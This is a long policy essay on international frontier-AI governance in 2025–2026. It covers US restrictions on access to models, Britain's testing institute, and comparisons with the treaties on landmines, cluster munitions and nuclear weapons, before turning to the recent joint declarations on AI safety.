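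In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as the names of the summits and the British institute already did. It suits a technical body whose members agree on how to measure models but not on what to do about the results, and it probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. Chatham House describes the network as loose and not designed for political action, and counts the United States as a member "on paper". Chatham House proposes using the network for crisis response, with shared warnings and teams that could help across borders.

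### The International AI Safety Report

The testing institutes produce evidence about particular models, while Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which dates from the Bletchley summit, collects evidence from the whole field. According to techUK, the report's secretariat is inside the British institute. An interim version involving 30 countries appeared in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. More than 100 experts wrote the second annual edition, according to BetaKit, and found that gaps in risk management could lead to harm as models improve.

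Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts decide what goes into the report. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster, which matters in a field that changes within months, and no government can weaken a finding. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to the conclusions by approving them.

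There is some evidence that governments read the report. Kyle (2025) sent the final version to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee on 29 January 2025. In another letter, about the renamed institute, Kyle cited the report's warning that risks might come from models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The June 2026 event at the British High Commission in Ottawa was about the second edition.

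All three examples involve the British government, which paid for the report and so has a reason to promote it. In these examples, officials circulated the report and used it to explain policies they already had. A government changing a budget or rule because of a finding would be evidence of influence, preferably if that government had not sponsored the work. Less visibly, the report may also help ministries without their own specialists, because they can start from an agreed summary instead of relying on company briefings.

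### How Washington closed and reopened access

In June 2026 the United States quickly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by restricting exports of the models after officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's built-in safeguards. The ban covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for American AI companies. The fullest account is *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

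The government used its export-control powers, though press accounts do not identify the regulation or order. These powers can apply to people inside the United States because American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. This would explain why the ban affected some of the industry's engineers.

Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. Technology companies called the government's approach unsystematic, and foreign governments complained that it punished allies. The European Commission said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. In August, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to new models.

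The restrictions were temporary, but Anthropic soon left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The company launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave early access only to vetted American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the refusal on 9 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by 25 September Anthropic had refused access a second time and OpenAI was also expected to withhold new models.

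Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. British officials suspected an American request, and later reports support that suspicion. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to a request from Washington that companies withhold their models from the institute. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that American authorities wanted to determine first that the models were secure. Around the start of June, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let American agencies test models for 30 days before release, so Britain was no longer the obvious government to turn to for testing.

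The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that American companies could again share models with Britain without going against the White House. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and executives together. The summit may therefore have helped to restore technical access, even though it looked like a search for prestige.

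Britain's reputation probably also helped, since the United States had something to lose by excluding capable testers. But expertise had not prevented the exclusion, and Washington made the decision to end it. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law requiring tests before sale would pressure the companies, but it could not force the American government to allow a model's export.

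### Could middle powers vouch for rivals' models?

More ambitiously, *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that testing skills could make middle powers useful to both leading AI states at once. Its premise is that large models are hard to understand. Even someone with full access to a model's weights may be unable to work out why it produced a particular answer, and methods that claim to explain its decisions can contradict one another. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy.

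Regulators therefore have to rely on procedures such as tests, audits and incident reports. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approved drugs without fully understanding how they worked, because clinical trials and later monitoring gave enough evidence. Whoever runs procedures that others trust then gains authority. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a technically able country with ties to both could certify them, as well as mediate and translate between the two. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and examines three.

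South Korea has the most material leverage. It is the world's second-largest semiconductor producer, and more than half its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers show that the United States will make exceptions for a country it needs, although in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. But South Korea was protecting its own companies and did not certify anything for either side.

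Singapore fits the theory more closely. It published a framework for managing AI in 2019, which industry groups have adopted, and it tries to make its rules compatible with those of the OECD, international standards bodies and its neighbours in Southeast Asia. Companies that operate under several sets of rules have reason to value that compatibility. But a framework for how a company manages AI is very different from a certificate that a rival's most powerful model is safe.

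According to Tran, India's influence came from setting the agenda, which did not require inspecting anyone's technology. As host of the G20 in 2023, India moved discussion towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations adopted similar wording.

None of the three cases therefore shows Washington or Beijing accepting a middle power's judgement about the other's AI, which would be the best support for the argument. Tran presents the work as an initial exploration of selected cases without a complete causal theory, and does not assume that the three governments were following a deliberate strategy.

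Britain has since made the offer openly. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it could be an "honest broker" in drawing up one set of global standards for frontier AI, according to LBC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain the best country to lead on global regulation. Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted Britain as a judge of the other's models. The Trump administration was keeping new models from British testers in September, and China had stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley. The two governments also agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to reopen a direct dialogue on AI safety, paused since 2024.

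The British institute's dependence on American access is itself an obstacle, because a certificate is only useful if the other side believes it. Imagine that Chinese officials think an American model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then an inspector approves it. If they think the inspector is independent and passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, then by Bayes' rule their estimate that the model is safe should rise to about 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If they think the inspector would pass 80% of dangerous models for fear of losing access, the same approval should raise their estimate only to about 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85).

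A credible broker would need access that neither state could easily withdraw, and probably inspectors both had accepted in advance. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, likewise argues that Britain needs support from both the United States and China to secure global guardrails through its G20 presidency.

Chatham House suggests a more modest job that Britain, Singapore and Switzerland are already suited to do. They could host private channels for officials to use during an AI-related cyber crisis, especially if direct talks between the US and China stall. The host would not have to inspect a model or judge who was telling the truth, but its technical staff could still help by explaining what an attack appeared to involve while the two governments decided whether to believe each other.

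## What has this kind of diplomacy achieved on weapons?

Britain lost its early access to new American models because the US government wanted it to, and regained it when that government changed its position. A country in that position might hope that a rule backed by enough governments would eventually influence larger states too. Coalitions of smaller states have tried to establish such rules for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and some of the same states are now trying to do so for military AI.

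### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In the mid-1990s governments discussed these mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened the limits on how armies could use the mines but did not ban them, because several military powers wanted to keep them.

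Canada then pursued a ban elsewhere. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first drafts, Belgium hosted a preparatory conference, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997. Full participants had to declare their support for a ban beforehand, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the result.

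At the mine ban talks in Norway, the United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The treaty could still be useful without it because many other countries made, sold or laid mines.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the convention banning anti-personnel mines over two days in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Membership later passed 160. *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines* (Dzheripa, 2026) lists the United States, China, India and Pakistan among the countries that never joined. Russia has also stayed out.

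A weapons ban can affect even countries that reject it. Their manufacturers lose foreign customers, their allies may refuse to store the weapon or help use it, and their governments attract criticism whenever their armies use it. Something like this happened with landmines. Countries that joined the ban destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States, which has not joined the ban, has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 Barack Obama's administration adopted most of the ban's terms everywhere except Korea.

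The convention does not fully explain this, because Congress had stopped American mine exports in 1992, five years before the signing. American restraint was also easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted the limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but approved mines for Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale invasion.

The casualty figures are also mixed. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, counted more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Global Rift reports at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. These totals include casualties from other unexploded weapons, and reporting from war zones is incomplete. Still, the convention probably saved many lives in countries that obeyed it, and did much less for people in wars where one side had never joined.

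### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like landmines. In November 2006 CCW members again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway immediately announced that it would hold negotiations outside the convention. It worked with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. The first conference took place in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin 15 months later.

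About 110 states have joined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Finland, Poland and Ukraine have not. The sponsors made an important concession to America's allies by letting members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapon. This made it easier for Britain, Canada and Germany to join, but it also reduced the pressure on the United States.

By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and the political climate. That is fairly good evidence that the treaty had some influence on a country outside it, although the United States had also just suspended sales to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen. That influence did not last through the war in Ukraine. Russia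 and Ukraine both used cluster munitions, and from July 2023 the United States supplied them to Ukraine despite objections from several allies that had joined the treaty. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave.

### Nuclear weapons

The sponsors of the nuclear ban faced states that valued the weapon far more. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since 1996. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, had not agreed on a final document at their 2015 review. Meanwhile, Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people.

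Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then took a proposal for negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in 2021. By late 2025, 95 states had signed it, and more than 70 had ratified or otherwise joined it.

No country that has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has nuclear weapons. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out of the treaty, including Canada and Norway, which had led the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions but did not take part in the 2017 negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO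 member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

Supporters argue that the treaty makes nuclear weapons less respectable, pointing to banks and pension funds that no longer invest in companies that make them. Critics reply that no government has given up a warhead because of it, and that the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. Both claims are true, but the critics' point matters more if the aim is to change what the nuclear powers do. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty has done no better recently. Its members ended another review without consensus in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

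### Five countries leave the landmine convention

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a country outside the convention and had seen how Russia fights. He promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime.

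Members can leave the Ottawa Convention simply by notifying the UN secretary-general, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Finland was moving to restart domestic production and planned to acquire a million mines. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence warned that the plan threatened to reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

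The convention is stricter with countries already at war, whose withdrawal takes effect only when the fighting ends. Ukraine says it has "suspended" its membership instead. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this because the convention does not allow suspension.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued against the withdrawals in July 2025. Governments wrote such treaties mainly to govern conduct in war, he said, so a country that follows them in peacetime and drops them when threatened undermines their purpose. The departing governments had a serious counterargument, that a ban binding only the defender can help the attacker. Their decision also suggests that a major power's refusal to join can weaken a treaty long after it is signed. Russia's absence mattered little to these countries while they thought an invasion unlikely, but became a reason to leave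 once they no longer did.

Military threat is not the whole explanation, however, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Its border is shorter than Finland's, but it also hosted the negotiations and would find withdrawal more embarrassing. Finland and Norway, which launched the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, therefore made opposite choices about an existing limit on their own armies.

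### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM and separate from the AI safety summits. They sought legally non-binding agreements on how armed forces should develop and use AI, and did not propose a ban.

| Summit | Result | Governments endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
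| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The text from The Hague was mostly general. In its preamble, quoted by Natorski, governments predicted that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations". They agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and invited one another to write national policies. The United States used the meeting to publish its own declaration on military AI, which dozens of its partners later endorsed but China did not. The Dutch and South Korean hosts had found wording that both leading AI states could accept, but the United States still preferred to write the more detailed rules itself.

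In Seoul, governments went further, agreeing that humans should keep control over the actions crucial to any use of nuclear weapons and that AI should not help anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. They also supported risk assessments and measures to help people understand and trust the systems they use. China attended but did not endorse the agreement.

Spain hosted the third summit, in A Coruña. The principles adopted there covered human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed them, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States and China declined.

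More detailed wording may have put some governments off, as it did at the AI safety summits. But the Trump administration had also replaced Biden's by then, and relations between the United States and Europe were tense, so the text was not the only change. Either way, after three years of work, fewer countries were making more specific promises, and the two with the most advanced military AI were no longer among them.

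### Votes at the United Nations

The same governments have also worked through the General Assembly. Austria has led a series of resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate resolution on military AI more broadly. The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on each text first, and the full Assembly normally votes a few weeks later.

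| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | For or did not vote |

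The first resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). By 2025 the General Assembly was urging CCW members to finish the elements of a legal instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The 2026 resolution called for negotiations (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

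The sponsors asked for more each time and kept almost all their votes, which is a diplomatic success, but they lost the support of the United States. The military AI resolution called only for informal exchanges in Geneva, yet the United States voted against that too, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

In a third vote, in December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Two middle powers, Britain and France, voted against, although both had supported human control in Seoul a year earlier. A nuclear-armed state may accept the principle but object to other countries writing the rule, or to a text that also refers to eliminating its weapons.

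### The deadlock in Geneva

General Assembly resolutions alone cannot create a treaty, and negotiations have stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Reaching agreement required a concession. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

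The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding agreement within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding one. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups.

The conference ended with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had supported regulation. Because the conference decides by consensus, their majority was not enough to adopt it.

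The obvious response is to negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and Norway did. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, says the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too strong, since members agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but the CCW has not banned or restricted another type of weapon in that time. The article gives the cluster munitions ban as an example of the alternative. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the conference that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions talks took.

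Leaving the CCW would be less effective this time. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the landmine convention, but in November they sided with South Korea and Turkey against binding rules on autonomous weapons and asked for a non-binding agreement. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could therefore lose many of the middle powers that build such weapons, as well as Russia and the United States. South Korea helped to start the REAIM summits and sponsors a UN resolution on military AI, but it supports rules only if they do not bind it. It faces North Korea, has an arms industry to protect, and never joined the landmine convention.

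China might be easier to win over than the voting record suggests. RBC-Ukraine lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", and Beijing risks little by sounding flexible while Moscow blocks the talks.

### Would the same methods work for frontier AI?

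The landmine campaign succeeded partly because mines were spread across many countries. If ten countries each held a tenth of the world's mines, to use invented numbers, a ban joined by seven of them would cover 70% of the mines, even if the three largest military powers refused. But if two countries held 95% of a technology and stayed out, a ban joined by every other country would cover only 5%. Frontier AI is much closer to the second case. A treaty signed by 120 governments without the United States and China could change how models are used in the signing countries, but it would apply to almost none of the places where companies develop them.

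Landmines were also of limited military value to most armies, which could use other weapons instead, and they were so cheap that no major industry depended on them. Frontier models, by contrast, are worth enormous sums to their developers, and governments expect them to help with intelligence, cyber operations and research. The withdrawals show that a country can change its view of even a minor weapon when it feels threatened, so an AI agreement reached in a calm period might not survive a crisis. It could also fail faster, because a developer that already had its chips could resume a paused training run almost immediately, whereas Finland was still preparing to make mines nine months after it left the convention.

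Campaigners could photograph a minefield and the people it had injured, which made violations embarrassing and gave voters a reason to care. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running office software, and the evidence of what the model can do is inside the company. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Public shame is less effective when outsiders cannot see the violation, which is one reason some proposals for an AI body include inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

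Frontier AI models are also harder to define than landmines. The landmine convention bans a device that a person sets off by touching or approaching it, and that definition will be as clear in 20 years as it was in 1997. A threshold based on computing power can become outdated as developers find more efficient methods. An agreement on frontier models would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would give members another chance to object.

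Frontier AI therefore resembles nuclear weapons more than landmines in ownership, value and secrecy, and the nuclear ban has the weakest record of the three treaties. But the comparison understates middle powers' leverage, because AI developers want customers in Canada and Japan and could lose business there, whereas nuclear powers do not sell warheads to either country.

Countries that have a dangerous technology may also want some limits on it for their own reasons. Ireland began pressing the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously supported its proposal in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Ireland helped keep the idea on the agenda, but the treaty succeeded because both superpowers feared more nuclear-armed states and the treaty let them keep their own weapons.

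Human control of nuclear weapons is a more recent example. China did not endorse that principle in Seoul in September 2024, but two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The middle powers' text may have helped make the wording familiar, though the two governments had their own reasons to agree and had been discussing AI directly. According to RBC-Ukraine, American officials said that Xi and Trump discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their November 2026 meeting. That same week in Geneva, the United States was still resisting a binding treaty on the subject.

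## What can a coalition achieve without the United States and China?

Middle powers have kept writing joint texts on AI without the United States and China. In autumn 2026 Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", France followed with the "Paris Call", and Britain began promoting a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. No leading AI state has accepted any of these texts, so they can affect frontier models only indirectly.

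### What a joint text could do

A joint text can coordinate national rules. Without one, Canada, Australia and Norway would each decide separately what counts as a serious AI incident, how quickly a company must report it and which tests a model must pass. If they agree on the answers first, each can write them into its own law, and a regulator in one country can accept test results from another. The United States and China do not have to join, because every government makes the rules for its own territory. But coordination fails if the text is too vague to turn into law, or if governments sign it but never legislate.

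Common rules also let companies meet one set of requirements instead of many. Suppose 20 countries each require a separate safety test costing $1 million. A developer would pay $20 million to sell in all of them, and might skip a small country where it expected to earn only $500,000. If all 20 accept one test that costs $3 million, the developer saves $17 million and can enter the small country at no extra cost. A company might well support such an agreement, but it saves money only if the countries would otherwise have required separate tests. If most of them would have required nothing, the shared test is a new cost, and a voluntary agreement gives a company little reason to bear it.

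Finally, a coalition's text can serve as a draft when the leading states want an agreement. Governments often want one urgently, after something has gone wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could briefly make global coordination on AI possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety and the 2008 crash did for finance. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Negotiators could work that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

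The convention required little of its members. A government had to report an accident that might affect other countries, but it did not have to open its reactors to inspectors. Chernobyl is therefore a better precedent for incident reporting than for limits on what companies may build.

The Chatham House researchers suggest drafting crisis plans for AI now and leaving arguments about enforcement, costs and sovereignty until governments decide whether to bring the plans into force. They add that some existing bodies could act without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Postponing the arguments makes it easier to start, but governments would then have to settle them when they had the least time. A draft may also be useless if the crisis differs from the one it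 was written for, or if the United States and China prefer to write their own.

### The September call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the names of the first 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, which could reflect a new signature or a count that includes Finland twice. Chatham House still counted 20 in October. The sponsors left the text open to other leaders, so the list may have grown since.

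The signatories range from Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore to Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Türkiye. Their text reflects this range by promising to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits and calling for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Neither India nor Japan signed, although India had pressed for something similar at its own summit in February.

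The call is a weak basis for national rules. It demands that companies make testing before release mandatory, but it asks governments only to develop common standards, strengthen transparency and share reports of serious incidents. Governments do not promise to pass a law. A company can require its own engineers to run a test, but it can drop that policy later, and several developers have already weakened their earlier safety pledges.

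The call's most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. A coalition could do some of this alone. Twenty governments can agree on standards for themselves, and they can hold an emergency meeting if somebody tells them that a model has crossed a threshold. But the call contains no thresholds and no procedure for deciding when a model has crossed one. The warning would have to come from the developer or from testers with access granted by the developer.

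Verification is much harder without the United States and China, because no outside body can inspect laboratories and data centres on their territory without permission. Ed Davey, the leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, wants an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The IAEA had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members when it began work in 1957. An AI agency that started without the United States and China could write standards and collect incident reports, but it could not check what their companies were building.

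The United States had announced its opposition three weeks before the call, when a White House official said that it would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). On 22 September, a day after the call, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

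### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a more detailed text, signed by fewer governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four civil-society organisations and ten companies also signed, the latter including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere. Early reports mentioned seven companies, possibly because executives from seven attended. The declaration's list dates from the evening of the meeting, and others can still sign.

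More governments took part than signed the declaration. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, citing the French presidency, reports that leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, along with the American treasury secretary, but none of their governments is on the Canadian list. Attendance shows that a government considers the subject worth discussing and may lead to a signature later, but it does not commit the government to anything in the declaration.

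Five of the six governments had already signed the September call, so France was the only new one. Fifteen of the original 20 countries, including Germany and Australia, did not sign the Paris Call, although some may not have been at the meeting and so may not have refused. The Paris Call added company signatures and detail. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do, a small country could compare models without testing them itself.

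The signatories also promised stronger early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers are to disclose known risks, have a way to shut down their systems, and let independent experts evaluate them. Governments are to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Liability could matter greatly, because a company that expects to pay for damage abroad has a reason to prevent it. But it requires legislation, and six governments have promised only to clarify who is liable.

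According to the French presidency, this was the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response. That overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had made joint commitments in Seoul in 2024. One of them, Mistral, had still not published its promised safety framework in July 2026. The Paris list does not include Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer.

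Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without their government, so a coalition can get promises from some American developers even while Washington objects to international rules. It is less clear whether the coalition can rely on those promises. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had kept new models from British testers, reportedly because Washington asked it to, and a company facing such a request is likely to follow its own government.

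### Britain's Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact has no text yet. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on it during Britain's presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. At the end of November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

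These aims come with few details about how to achieve them. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, from the Greek news site enikos.gr, summarises Politico's interviews with people close to the discussions. One of them said that Burnham and his team were still working on the principles during the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

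Some people in the British government plan to begin with technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, many of which are already under discussion. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and they expect the United States, China or both to resist it. This is a sensible order for building support, but because companies would be checking themselves at first, the early stage would satisfy the guardrail on independent experts only if the standards gave outsiders a right to see the models.

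The timetable is also slow. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, yet that is when he hopes to complete the compact. Jonathan Black, who used to prepare G20 summits for British prime ministers, expects Burnham to speak in general terms when the leaders meet in Florida in December 2026, and detailed talks to follow in 2027. He said that leaders' negotiators usually settle the outline of what a summit will try to agree in their meetings up to March. Britain therefore has about four months to turn its aims into a draft that other governments can amend.

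Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN that the G20's small working groups had succeeded then because they produced principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The comparison supports his method, but he lacks the American backing that the G20 had. In November 2008, President George W. Bush invited the G20 leaders to Washington because American banks were failing and he needed other governments to act. Trump has no comparable reason to want an agreement on AI, at least for now.

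Another difficulty is that Britain intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government has some reason to wait, since it may otherwise have to rewrite its law to match the agreement. But a voluntary compact would have legal force only through national laws, and other countries may doubt a sponsor that has not passed one. British officials have threatened to legislate if developers do not give the government full sight of new models, as Hughes reports, and ministers are considering a legal duty to report serious incidents. Enacting that duty before Manchester would give the negotiators a working example.

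### The Carolina Principles

The United States has its own text, which nominally has far more support. At a technology meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, G20 ministers endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which the Trump administration had proposed. Business Standard reports that they call for separate rules for sectors such as health and finance, and advise governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. Under the principles, governments should also work closely with companies on vetting new technologies and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that every G20 member had agreed, including China and Russia.

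| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Finland and Norway | France | Britain | United States |
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Proposed for November 2027 | September 2026 |
| Main demands | Testing before release, incident reporting, a possible international institution | Common evaluations, public results, incident reporting, clearer liability | Human control, transparency, independent checks, public benefit | Sector rules, no new AI regulators, attention to the cost of delay |
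| Support | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups on the first list | No signatories yet | All G20 members, through their ministers |
| Notable absentees | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany, Google, Meta | Not yet known | None in the G20 |
| Enforcement | None | None | None proposed so far | None |

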